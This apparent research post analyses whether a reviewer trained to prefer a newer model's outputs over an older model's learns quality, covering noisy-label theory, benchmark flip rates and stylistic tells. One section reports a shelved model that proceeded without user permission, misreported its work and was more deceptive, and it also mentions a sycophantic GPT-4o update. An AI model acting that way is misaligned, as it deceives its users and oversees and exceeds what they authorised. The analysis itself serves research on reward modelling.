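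The flip counts and accuracy gains together determine the label's accuracy. The next table applies the formula to one benchmark of each type, with the newer model's gain in percentage points in brackets. The results for GSM8K and MBPP are approximate because Sheng and Lu dropped answers that reached the length limit.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 54% (+2.1) | 70% (+3.1) | 57% (+2.8) |
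| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 48% (−0.6) | 64% (+4.8) | 59% (+2.2) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 55% (+1.8) | 69% (+12.7) | 79% (+9.4) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 65% (+8.2) | 79% (+9.2) | 71% (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 75% (+14.2) | 94% (+35.6) | 80% (+15.0) |

For ordinary updates between released models, the age label is right in somewhere between half and four fifths of the pairs where correctness differs. The only result above 90% came from a gain of almost 36 points. Llama 3.1 was better than Llama 3 on five of the six benchmarks and slightly worse on MMLU-Pro, where the label would have been wrong more often than right. A developer who knows only that the newer model is better on average can't tell which tasks are exceptions.

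If the label means that every output from the older model is bad, its accuracy varies even more, and depends on the difficulty of the task rather than the size of the update. The label would be correct for only 9% of Qwen2.5's answers on GSM8K, where the model solved 1,196 of 1,319 problems, but for about 91% of Mistral v0.2's answers on MATH, where the model solved about 9% of the problems.

These models are small, and Sheng and Lu turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. On the multiple-choice tests, the models also had to answer without working through the question first. Today's leading models would get nearly all GSM8K problems right, which would make an age label worse on that benchmark. If the older model is correct on 97% of questions and the newer on 98%, with independent errors, 95% of pairs are ties, and rejecting every old output is wrong 97% of the time. For leading models, age labels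 are more useful on tasks where both generations still fail often.

### Can a developer find the mislabelled pairs?

If flips were mostly questions on which the older model had been unsure, a developer could drop those pairs and keep the rest. Sheng and Lu tested this by measuring the probability that the older model was less confident in a flip than in an answer the newer model also got right, where 0.5 is no better than random. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence identified flips fairly well, with values from 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, the values ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, so the newer model failed many coding problems that the older model had solved confidently.

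The newer model's confidence is a better guide on multiple-choice questions, but only if you already know which of the older model's answers were correct. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 0.82 to 0.85 with that knowledge and 0.59 to 0.63 without it. Signals that compare the two models' token probabilities did better in some cases, but no signal was best across tasks or updates.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the older model. In the three cases they report, the best signal available for the test caught 29% to 40% of the flips. With the signals that compare the two models, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, because the older model also got some questions wrong that the newer one would have answered correctly. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer would probably do somewhat worse. Removing the label's errors without ground truth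 looks difficult, at least with the signals they tried.

### Checkpoints from a single training run

EvoLM took its older answers from the same training run as its newer ones, and the two checkpoints might be only 20 steps apart. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that many answers changed from right to wrong during a training run, as well as from wrong to right. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, by reinforcement learning or by imitation of a stronger model's correct solutions, and saved eight checkpoints per run.

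In the reinforcement-learning run of Qwen2.5-7B, the final checkpoint solved 39.7% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but 58.7% had been solved by at least one checkpoint. The final model thus failed on 19.0% of the problems that some version of it had solved, counted as a share of the whole benchmark. Across all their runs and the three main benchmarks, this share ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. (Their abstract describes the range as a share of the final model's errors, but their definition and results use all questions.)

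A question counts toward these figures if any of the eight checkpoints got it right, so they are higher than flip rates between two checkpoints would be. The highest, 56.1%, comes from the hardest subset of GPQA, a test with four options per question. Eight independent guesses at such a question would include a correct one 90% of the time.

Guessing can't explain the results on the AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Li, Xu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each problem from 2024. Spreading the attempts across all eight checkpoints, instead of taking all 64 from the final one, raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points. Choosing the most common answer gave accuracy above 21% with the older checkpoints included, compared with 13% for the final checkpoint alone. The older checkpoints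 therefore contributed correct answers that the final one rarely or never produced, and an age label would have marked all of those as rejects.

They also compared 13 published reasoning models with the models they were fine-tuned from. On average across three benchmarks, each fine-tuned model failed on 6.1% to 16.0% of questions that its starting model had answered correctly. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, for example, raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 42.5% to 56.6%, but 9.2% of the questions were ones its starting model got right and it got wrong. An age label would be right for 72% of the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. S1.1-1.5B did worse than its starting model on all three benchmarks. Accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 18.7% to 11.7%, and an age label would be right for only 27% of the questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't.

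### Answers that are neither right nor wrong

For essays, summaries and advice, a comparison usually relies on preferences. Many leaderboards collect votes between two models' answers to the same prompt and turn them into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. If one model leads another by d points, its expected win rate is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Newer model's lead in Elo points | Newer answer wins | Older answer wins |
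|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 53% | 47% |
| 50 | 57% | 43% |
| 100 | 64% | 36% |
| 200 | 76% | 24% |

When the newer model leads by 100 points, voters still prefer the older model's answer in about a third of comparisons, and an age label would be wrong in each of those. The label would be right 90% of the time if the lead were about 380 points.

Draws complicate the conversion, because these ratings usually count a draw as half a win. In the running example, if voters cared only about correctness, the newer model would score 60%, a lead of about 70 points. That lead would be the same whether the older model alone was right on 12% of questions or on none, because the rating reflects only the average score, not how much of the older model's 40% comes from draws.

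Echterhoff and colleagues came close to a head-to-head comparison of older and newer models on dialogue summaries. They scored each summary by the words it shared with a reference summary, so ties were rare. Llama 2's summary scored lower than Llama 1's on 49% of the dialogues. Phi 1.5, a much larger improvement over its predecessor, scored lower than Phi 1 on 33%, which would correspond to a lead of about 126 Elo points if there were no ties. Phi 2 scored lower than Phi 1.5 on 55% of the dialogues, although it scored 18 points higher on GSM8K.

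Shared words are a crude measure of a summary's quality, and many of these differences are probably too small for a reader to notice. But an age label ignores the size of the difference, so it marks a summary that is worse by a single word as a reject, just like one that gets the dialogue wrong.

### Newer versions that were worse in one respect

Developers normally release a model because it did better in their own tests, but those tests can miss problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. If OpenAI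 had trained a reviewer on answers from those two versions, labelled by the model's age, the sycophantic answers would have been labelled as the ones to accept.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after finding a problem of this kind. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was more capable at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them, but worse at staying within the limits users had set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. All three draw on a Wall Street Journal account, which quotes OpenAI's head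 of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

Neither case shows how often the older model's answers were better, because OpenAI has not published comparisons by prompt. Both do show that a single age label covers every quality of an output at once. If GPT-6.1 Astra completed a task but described its work falsely, and its predecessor left the task unfinished but said so accurately, the age label would mark both the finished work and the false report as better. A reviewer that scores task completion and honest reporting separately could get both right, but only if the developer has labels for each.

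## When can a reviewer learn quality from age labels alone?

In the running example, the age label is wrong for 60 of every 100 old outputs. A reviewer trained only on age labels can still learn to rank correct answers above wrong ones, provided that correct answers look the same whichever generation wrote them, and wrong answers do too. With enough data, it can then rank them as well as a reviewer trained on correctness labels. Under this condition, the generations differ only in how often they are right, so whatever makes an output look new also makes it look correct.

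### Two mixtures of correct and wrong answers

Take any text, and let L be how many times likelier it is to appear among correct answers than among wrong ones. A text that appears only among wrong answers has L = 0, and a text that reveals nothing about correctness has L = 1. Under the condition above, both generations draw from the same pool of correct answers and the same pool of wrong ones, in different proportions. The newer generation draws 80% of its outputs from the correct pool and the older one 60%, so

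P(newer writes the text) / P(older writes the text) = (0.8L + 0.2) / (0.6L + 0.4)

An ideal reviewer learns this ratio from age labels, just as the discriminator in adversarial distillation learns the ratio between teacher and student. With equal numbers of old and new outputs, the ratio determines the probability that a text is new.

| L | New-to-old ratio | Probability of being new |
|---|---|---|
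| 0 (surely wrong) | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 1 (no evidence) | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.21 | 55% |
| Infinite (surely correct) | 1.33 | 57% |

Counting confirms the two ends of the table. If each generation answers 100 questions, the newer model produces 80 of the 140 correct answers (57%) and 20 of the 60 wrong ones (33%). The probabilities span a narrow range, but they always rise with L, so ranking outputs by how new they look gives the same order as ranking them by how correct they look.

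Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) proved in *Classification without labels* that the best classifier for telling apart two mixtures of the same two classes is also the best one for telling apart the classes themselves, if the first mixture has the larger share of the first class. Here the classes are correct and incorrect answers, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two samples. Let L be an answer's likelihood among correct answers divided by its likelihood among incorrect ones. The ratio of its likelihoods in the two samples has slope (f₁ − f₂) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)² with respect to L, which is positive whenever f₁ is larger, so both ratios rank answers in the same order. Training the classifier doesn't require knowing f₁ or f₂, but if f₁ is smaller, the same training produces exactly the reverse ranking.

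Statisticians reach the same result by treating the age label as a noisy correctness label. In the running example, the label is wrong for 43% of correct answers (60 of 140) and 33% of wrong answers (20 of 60). Under the condition, those rates are the same for every text within a class, so this is class-conditional label noise. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013), which extends a conference paper of the same name by Scott, Blanchard and Handy (2013), requires the mislabelled shares of the two samples to add up to less than 100%. Here, 60% of the old outputs are correct and 20% of the new ones are wrong, so the sum is 80%. For age labels, the sum is below 100% exactly when the newer generation is more accurate. An older generation that is right 90% of the time and a newer one that is right 95% of the time would still meet the requirement, with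 a sum of 95%.

Blanchard and colleagues worked on detectors that measure neutrons from nuclear material. These detectors also pick up gamma rays, which the same material emits, so even a laboratory can't collect a pure sample of neutrons. Roughly half of the pulses in a "neutron" sample may come from gamma rays.

### An experiment with particle jets

Metodiev and colleagues tested their theorem on a similar problem. Quarks and gluons from particle collisions turn into sprays of particles called jets. Physicists can't label individual jets in real data, but they can collect samples that are richer in one kind than the other. Metodiev and colleagues simulated both kinds and mixed them into two samples, one with 80% quark jets and the other with 20%. They trained a small neural network to tell the samples apart using five measurements of each jet. With 150,000 training jets, the network separated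 quarks from gluons about as well as a network trained on the true labels. Performance fell as the quark shares of the two samples got closer, though less with 150,000 training jets than with 25,000.

These were favourable conditions. The shares differed by 60 percentage points, three times the difference in the running example. Both samples also came from the same pool of simulated jets, which guaranteed that jets of each kind looked alike in both. Metodiev and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed in real data, because a quark jet from one type of collision differs slightly from a quark jet from another. A developer comparing two generations of a model has the same problem.

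Reward models for language also tolerate many random label errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3% on RewardBench after training on the original labels, 75.7% when half of the labels were arbitrary, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were. Those errors were random, so they contained no pattern for the model to learn. Errors in age labels are random in this sense only if the condition holds.

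### Choosing a cut-off

Even with a correct ranking, the developer still needs a cut-off for accepting outputs. An age score of 50%, which corresponds to an L of 1, is too strict a cut-off if the reviewer will judge the newer generation's outputs. Those are correct 80% of the time, so a text that gives no evidence either way still has an 80% chance of being correct. The reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by accepting any text with L above 0.25, which corresponds to an age score of 42%. Blanchard and colleagues show that a cut-off of 50% minimises errors only when correct and wrong answers are equally common.

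Metodiev and colleagues describe a way to check a cut-off using samples whose shares of each class are known. Suppose that a reviewer accepts 74% of new outputs and 58% of old ones. If it accepts a share c of correct answers and a share w of wrong answers, then

0.8c + 0.2w = 0.74 and 0.6c + 0.4w = 0.58

The solution is c = 0.9 and w = 0.1, so this reviewer accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A developer can calculate these rates from benchmark accuracies without grading any individual output, if the accuracies apply to these outputs and the condition holds. If the reviewer accepted every new output and no old ones, the equations would give c = 2, an acceptance rate of 200%. An impossible rate like this would show that the reviewer was using something other than correctness.

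### The ceiling on guessing age

A reviewer that uses only correctness can't be very good at guessing age. Its best strategy is to guess "new" for every correct answer and "old" for every wrong one. Over 100 outputs from each generation, that is right for 80 new outputs and 40 old ones, or 60% of the total. In general,

highest possible accuracy on age = (1 + newer generation's accuracy − older generation's accuracy) / 2

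A reviewer could guess the age of outputs with 58% accuracy by using an irrelevant feature and ignoring correctness altogether, so an accuracy below 60% proves little. A reviewer that reaches 75% on fresh outputs must be using something else. The outputs have to be fresh because the reviewer may have memorised the ones it trained on, and there have to be enough of them to rule out luck. With 1,000 outputs, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

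Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, extend this limit to reviewers that judge correctness imperfectly. They use the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on the two classes. In the running example, their formula becomes

balanced error on age = 0.2 × balanced error on correctness + 0.4

A perfect judge of correctness has a balanced error of 40% on age, and a coin flip has 50%. The reviewer that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has 42%. The same straight-line relation holds for the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The reviewer with the lowest balanced error on age would therefore also have the lowest on correctness, so a developer could use age labels to choose between reviewers. But if the condition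 fails, the developer may select the reviewer that is best at recognising the older model by features unrelated to correctness.

Menon and colleagues also show how to recover the two accuracies from the age scores alone. If "low" and "high" are the lowest and highest scores of a well-trained reviewer, then, with equal numbers of old and new outputs,

share of new outputs that are wrong = 2 × low × (high − 0.5) / (high − low)

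share of old outputs that are correct = 2 × (1 − high) × (0.5 − low) / (high − low)

Scores of 33.3% and 57.1% give 20% and 60%, which match the running example. The formulas assume that some texts are recognisably correct and others recognisably wrong, which may not hold for difficult proofs. They also fail when the reviewer recognises age by something other than correctness. A reviewer that always identified the author would give scores of 0 and 1, and the formulas would imply that every new output is correct and every old one wrong.

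Menon and colleagues flipped labels at random in several standard datasets. When they flipped 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other, the balanced error on handwritten digits rose only from 3.63% to 4.06%. On a smaller dataset of spam emails, it rose from 6.93% to 10.52%. In the running example, 43% of correct answers and 33% of wrong ones have the wrong label, so the labels are noisier than in either test.

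### Correcting the loss when both accuracies are known

A developer who knows how accurate each model generation is can use those accuracies to correct the loss. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) derives a loss that uses two unlabelled sets and equals, on average, the loss that true labels would give. It also proves that no such correction exists for a single unlabelled set, so old outputs alone would not be enough, even if the developer knew their accuracy exactly.

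Let p be the newer generation's accuracy, q the older one's, and r the share of correct answers among the outputs that the reviewer will eventually judge. For each output, let A be the reviewer's loss if the right decision is to accept it, and R its loss if the right decision is to reject it. The corrected loss is the sum of two averages:

over new outputs: [(1 − q) × r × A − q × (1 − r) × R] / (p − q)

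over old outputs: [p × (1 − r) × R − (1 − p) × r × A] / (p − q)

If the reviewer will judge the newer generation, r is 0.8, and the corrected loss is the average of 1.6A − 0.6R over new outputs plus the average of 0.8R − 0.8A over old outputs. Suppose each mistake has a loss of 1. If the reviewer accepts everything, A = 0 and R = 1 for every output, so the corrected loss is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. This is the true error rate, since 20% of the new outputs are wrong. If the reviewer rejects everything, A = 1 and R = 0, so the corrected loss is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, which is also the true error rate.

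Lu and colleagues tested the method on images divided into two classes. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 2.31% when one class made up 90% of one training set and 10% of the other, 3.01% with 80% and 20%, and 4.24% with 70% and 30%. The method also worked when the shares they gave it were off by up to a fifth, with the error rate in the 70% and 30% case staying between 4.19% and 4.25%. A developer would therefore not need to know the models' exact accuracies, at least when they are far apart. But even the smallest of these three gaps, 40 points, is twice the gap in the running example. The researchers also drew both sets from the same images, so each class looked the same in both.

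Corrections of this kind have helped less in language-model training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports results for reward models trained on preference labels, some of which were flipped. Correcting the loss for the flip rates raised the share of variance the model explained from 8.7% to 11.6% on one dataset, from 39.5% to 40.9% on another and from 64.2% to 66.8% on a third.

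A developer with outputs from more than two model generations could use all of them. *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions* (2019) combines corrected losses from several sets and weights each set by its size and how corrupted its labels are.

### When the condition fails

All of these results depend on correct answers looking alike across generations, and on wrong answers looking alike too. Differences in style are probably the most common reason this condition fails, but it can also fail between two generations that write in exactly the same style.

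Suppose that wrong answers are either careless slips or plausible errors, and that the newer generation of models makes fewer slips but more plausible errors.

| Kind of answer | Older generation | Newer generation | Probability of being new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| Careless slip | 35% | 5% | 13% |
| Plausible error | 5% | 15% | 75% |

A reviewer that can tell the three kinds of answer apart will rank plausible errors above correct answers, because plausible errors are the most typical of the newer generation. The sycophantic GPT-4o update may have produced such answers. Training the generator against this reviewer would encourage plausible errors.

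A third generation might help. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (2026) extends the physics method to more than two classes, provided there are at least as many samples as classes. With three kinds of answer, a developer would need at least three generations that produce them in sufficiently different proportions. Each kind would still have to look the same in every generation, or the problem would have no well-defined solution.

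Developers often have old outputs saved from earlier use, when users may have been asking different questions. Suppose that geometry questions are three times as common among the new outputs as among the old ones, and algebra questions are a third as common. Even if both generations have their usual accuracies on both subjects, a wrong geometry answer has a 60% chance of being new, while a correct algebra answer has only a 31% chance. The reviewer would still rank answers to the same question correctly, but any single cut-off would favour geometry. If the saved questions were also easier, the old outputs could be correct more often than the new ones, and the whole ranking would reverse. A developer can avoid these problems by having both generations answer the same questions.

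**Questions of different difficulty.** Even when both generations answer the same questions, differences in difficulty can limit what age labels teach, because the reviewer usually sees the question as well as the answer. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both generations always solve 60, only the newer one solves another 20, and neither solves the last 20. A reviewer that recognises these groups would give a correct answer to one of the first 60 a 50% chance of being new, and would give a wrong answer to one of the last 20 the same chance. Age labels teach it about correctness only on the 20 questions that the newer generation alone solves. Its accuracy on age is still exactly 60%, so comparing that accuracy with the ceiling would not reveal the problem.

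**A domain where the newer generation is worse.** Suppose that three quarters of the questions are about mathematics and the rest about law. The older generation is right on 55% of the mathematics questions and 75% of the law questions, and the newer one on 85% and 65%. The overall accuracies are still 60% and 80%, but a reviewer that recognises the subject would learn these age scores:

| Subject | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
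|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61% | 25% |
| Law | 46% | 58% |

In law, the reviewer would rank wrong answers above correct ones even with unlimited data, because the age label there is evidence against correctness. Using both subject and correctness, it could predict age with 62.5% accuracy. This is only slightly above the 60% ceiling, so a small test might miss the reversal. Llama 3.1 scored slightly lower than Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that such reversals do happen.

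*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, for every input, the probability that a correct example is labeled incorrect and the probability that an incorrect example is labeled correct add up to less than 1. Law violates this requirement here. Agreeing with the truth on average isn't enough. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that when error rates vary from input to input, reliable learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. A developer who relies only on age labels is therefore making a strong assumption about the data.

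### How the signal fades as the generations converge

Even if the condition holds perfectly, the age label contains less information as the older generation's accuracy approaches the newer one's. In the table below, the newer generation's accuracy is fixed at 80%. The last column compares the number of outputs needed for similar precision with the number needed in the running example.

| Older generation's accuracy | Age score, surely correct | Age score, surely wrong | Ceiling on guessing age | Outputs needed |
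|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% | about 0.1 times |
| 40% | 67% | 25% | 70% | 0.25 times |
| 60% | 57% | 33% | 60% | 1 |
| 70% | 53% | 40% | 55% | 4 times |
| 78% | 51% | 48% | 51% | 100 times |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

The last column follows from the error bounds of Menon and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues, which are inversely proportional to the gap in accuracy. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of outputs, so a gap ten times smaller requires about 100 times as much data. These are worst-case bounds, and less data may be enough in practice. The corrected loss has the same problem. With accuracies of 78% and 80%, its average over new outputs is the average of 8.8A − 7.8R. These two large terms nearly cancel, so small random errors in either can outweigh the result.

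For an individual output, the relative difference in error rates matters as well as the accuracy gap. If the older generation is correct 97% of the time and the newer one 98%, the newer one makes a third fewer errors. An answer that is certainly wrong then has a 40% chance of coming from the newer generation, clearly below the 50.3% chance for one that is certainly correct. But both generations make so few errors that the reviewer would see few examples.

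More data also doesn't stop other differences between the generations from affecting the scores. In the running example, correctness can raise the new-to-old ratio to at most 1.33. A feature unrelated to correctness that appears in 30% of new outputs and 20% of old ones has a ratio of 1.5, so it would raise an output's score more than being correct would. *Simulation-Assisted Decorrelation for Resonant Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the same limit in physics, where the method can find a signal only if it separates the two samples more than their backgrounds do. Its remedy is to penalise the classifier for telling apart simulated versions of the samples that contain no signal. The equivalent for a reviewer would be to penalise it for telling the generations apart on answers known to be correct.

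Another option is to widen the gap. *Strong CWoLa* (2025) replaces one of the two mixtures with a pure sample of the signal. Similarly, a developer who could test the new outputs might keep only the correct ones as accepts and leave the old outputs ungraded. In the running example, this would widen the gap from 20 points to 40. It requires correctness labels only for the new outputs.

Choosing an even older generation also widens the gap, but it probably makes the condition less plausible, because the models are more likely to differ in style and in the errors they make. Neighbouring checkpoints are more alike but provide a weaker signal. EvoLM's comparison of different step gaps does not settle which effect matters more.

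## Does the reviewer learn quality or the older model's style?

Two generations of a model usually differ in style as well as accuracy. The older one may begin every answer with the same phrase, or put headings on replies that don't need them. These stylistic tells show which generation wrote a text, but not whether the text is correct. A reviewer trained on age labels learns to use any tell it can detect, and a common tell can affect its scores far more than correctness does.

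### How a tell outweighs correctness

Suppose that in the running example a tell appears in 95% of old outputs and 5% of new ones, and that correct and wrong answers are equally likely to contain it. Its presence divides the odds that a text is new by 19, and its absence multiplies them by 19. Correctness changes the same odds much less. A correct answer multiplies them by 1.33 and a wrong one by 0.5. With equal numbers of old and new outputs, an ideal reviewer would learn these probabilities of being new:

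| Answer | Without the tell | With the tell |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 7% |
| Wrong | 90% | 3% |

The reviewer scores a wrong answer without the tell far above a correct answer with it. If we pick a correct answer from the older model and a wrong one from the newer model at random, the reviewer scores the wrong one higher 90% of the time.

Within each column, the correct answer still scores higher, so an ideal reviewer could rank the newer generation's outputs fairly well among themselves. But training does little to teach a real reviewer that difference. Guessing age from the tell alone is right 95% of the time. Also knowing whether the answer is correct never changes the guess, and it lowers the cross-entropy only from 0.199 to 0.194. Without the tell, it would lower the cross-entropy from 0.693 to 0.669, about five times as much. A stock phrase is also much easier to detect than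 an error in a proof, so the reviewer will probably learn the phrase first, and learning correctness after that would barely lower the cross-entropy.

A much weaker tell can cause the same reversal. If it appeared in 63% of old outputs and 37% of new ones, a wrong answer without it would still score 46%, while a correct answer with it would score 44%. Several weak tells can also combine into a strong one, because each independent tell multiplies the odds.

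### Can a classifier recognise a model by its text?

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models made by different companies. They trained a classifier on most of these answers to identify which model wrote each one. It was right on 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

Word choice accounted for much of this. After Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each answer, the classifier was still right 88.9% of the time. When they kept only the formatting and replaced the text with a placeholder, it was right 73.1% of the time. Given only the first token of an answer (a word or part of a word), it was right about 50% of the time. ChatGPT's answers, for example, often began with "certainly", while Claude's tended to use phrases such as "according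 to the text".

Models from competing companies probably differ more from each other than two generations of one model do. Accuracy at telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. But *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that models trained on exactly the same data could still have recognisable outputs, even when their training differed only in the random seed.

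Training data can also pass distinctive features of one model's writing to another model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. A newer model trained on its predecessor's answers may therefore keep many of the predecessor's distinctive features, while a change of training data may introduce new ones.

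### Successive versions of one family

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They trained classifiers to tell pairs of Llama models apart by their answers to 799 mostly open-ended prompts. For the second column of results, they subtracted the average representation of all the models' answers to a prompt from the representation of each answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

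| Pair | Each answer alone (%) | Relative to the prompt's average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4 | 63.3 |

These accuracies are far below the 95% in the worked example, but a single tell that identified the generation 66.4% of the time, equally well for older and newer outputs, would still rank some wrong answers above correct ones in the running example. A large reviewer trained on many more outputs would probably identify the generation more accurately than these simple classifiers. But the classifiers may have partly detected real differences in quality, since nobody checked whether the answers were equally good.

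Models are also easier to tell apart on some tasks than on others. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish models from eight families. It was right on 95% of answers that gave advice or argued a case, but on only 36% of answers that rewrote a given text, a task that leaves a model less freedom in what to write. Guessing would give 12.5%. This is a problem for age labels because they are most attractive for open-ended tasks without reference answers, where a reviewer could more easily learn to recognize the older model instead of judging quality.

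Neighbouring checkpoints probably have fewer tells. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems, then applied the resulting weight change at different strengths. Each Llama version was hard to distinguish from the next weaker one, but the stronger the version, the easier it was to distinguish from the original model. Qwen's neighbouring versions were sometimes easier to tell apart. This experiment varied the size of one finished update, so it only approximates a sequence of training checkpoints. But it suggests that widening the gap between checkpoints, which strengthens the correctness signal, also strengthens the tells.

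Style can change abruptly between released models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts of scientific papers, then trained detectors to distinguish the rewrites from the originals. Twenty of the versions had a predecessor from the same company in the study. For 18 of these, a detector trained only on the predecessors caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but it caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Detectors generally transferred worse between versions whose vocabularies differed more. Because these detectors separated human text from model text, the results are only indirect evidence about whether a reviewer can tell an older model's text from a newer one's.

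*Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) found that newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate", words that readers once associated with ChatGPT. GPT-5 nano also lacked the strong preference for "furthermore" found in the other models in the study. A reviewer trained on age labels could therefore learn to penalise "delve" without learning to judge the argument around it.

Model families keep part of their style across versions. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), Ko, Lee and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise five model families from the oldest of four versions in each. With Sun and colleagues' method, accuracy was 99.6% on those versions and 72.0% on later ones. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) also reports that its errors were concentrated on related models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

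### Reviewers that learned the easier cue

A reviewer could ignore a tell that a classifier can be trained to find. But training on source labels rewards the reviewer for using it, and robotics experiments show how strong this effect can be. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) trained simulated robot arms to imitate human operators. A discriminator learned to separate images of the human demonstrations from images of the robot's own attempts, and its score was the robot's reward.

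In one task, the robot had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator memorised where the blocks had started in each of the 100 human demonstrations, so it could perfectly distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's attempts, regardless of the robot's skill. The robot's best reward in the first 12 hours was about 30 out of 200, compared with about 165 without the extra blocks. It did much better when Żołna and colleagues started its attempts from the same block positions as the demonstrations, which made those positions useless as a cue. The discriminator also classified 25 newly recorded human demonstrations as the robot's work.

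The discriminator relies more on such cues as the robot improves. Early on, it can identify the robot by its clumsy movements, but later those movements resemble the operator's, while irrelevant details still differ. Age labels have the same problem. If the two generations in the running example were 78% and 80% correct, a correct answer would multiply the odds that it came from the newer model by only 1.03, while the tell could still change those odds by a factor of 19.

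*Right in the Right Way* reports a similar effect in language models. In its story-writing experiment, a discriminator learned to tell human stories from a generator's. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generator's stories varied widely during training. In a second version, another model first condensed each story into a short description of features such as plot, style and tone, and the discriminator saw only that description. Training became more stable, and the generator's stories earned higher rewards from a separate judge of quality. The discriminator was separating human text from model text rather than an older model's text from a newer one's, but length could reveal the source in either case.

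A reviewer can learn shortcuts even when its labels are about quality. In *RightDiff* (2026), a reviewer had to describe the differences between two answers before choosing the better one. A version rewarded only for picking the winner earned about as much of that reward as the full method, but the reasons it gave agreed less and less with the reference reasons. It had begun to guess from surface cues. This worked on simple benchmarks but failed on harder ones, so an easy test set could make such a reviewer look reliable.

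In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learned to separate reference answers from a generator's answers, and its estimate was the generator's only reward. The generator's reasoning improved, which suggests that a capable judge can learn more than superficial differences. However, the expected answers were numbers, expressions or formulas, which leave little room for style. The accepted answers were also references, so source and correctness were much more closely linked than they would be under an age label.

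### What the generator learns from such a reviewer

If the newer generation trains against the ideal reviewer from the worked example, its outputs start with an average score of 90.6%. If it stopped using the tell and remained 80% correct, the average would rise to 95.1%. If it corrected every error but kept the tell, the average would rise only to 91.7%. Dropping the older model's tell would therefore raise the score about four times as much as becoming perfectly accurate, and it would be far easier.

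In this simplified example, once the generator had dropped the tell, it could raise its score further only by being more correct. A real generator would probably have other habits to change. If the developer also kept retraining the reviewer with recent outputs as the rejected examples, each change of style could create a new tell, and the generator could keep changing its style without making fewer mistakes.

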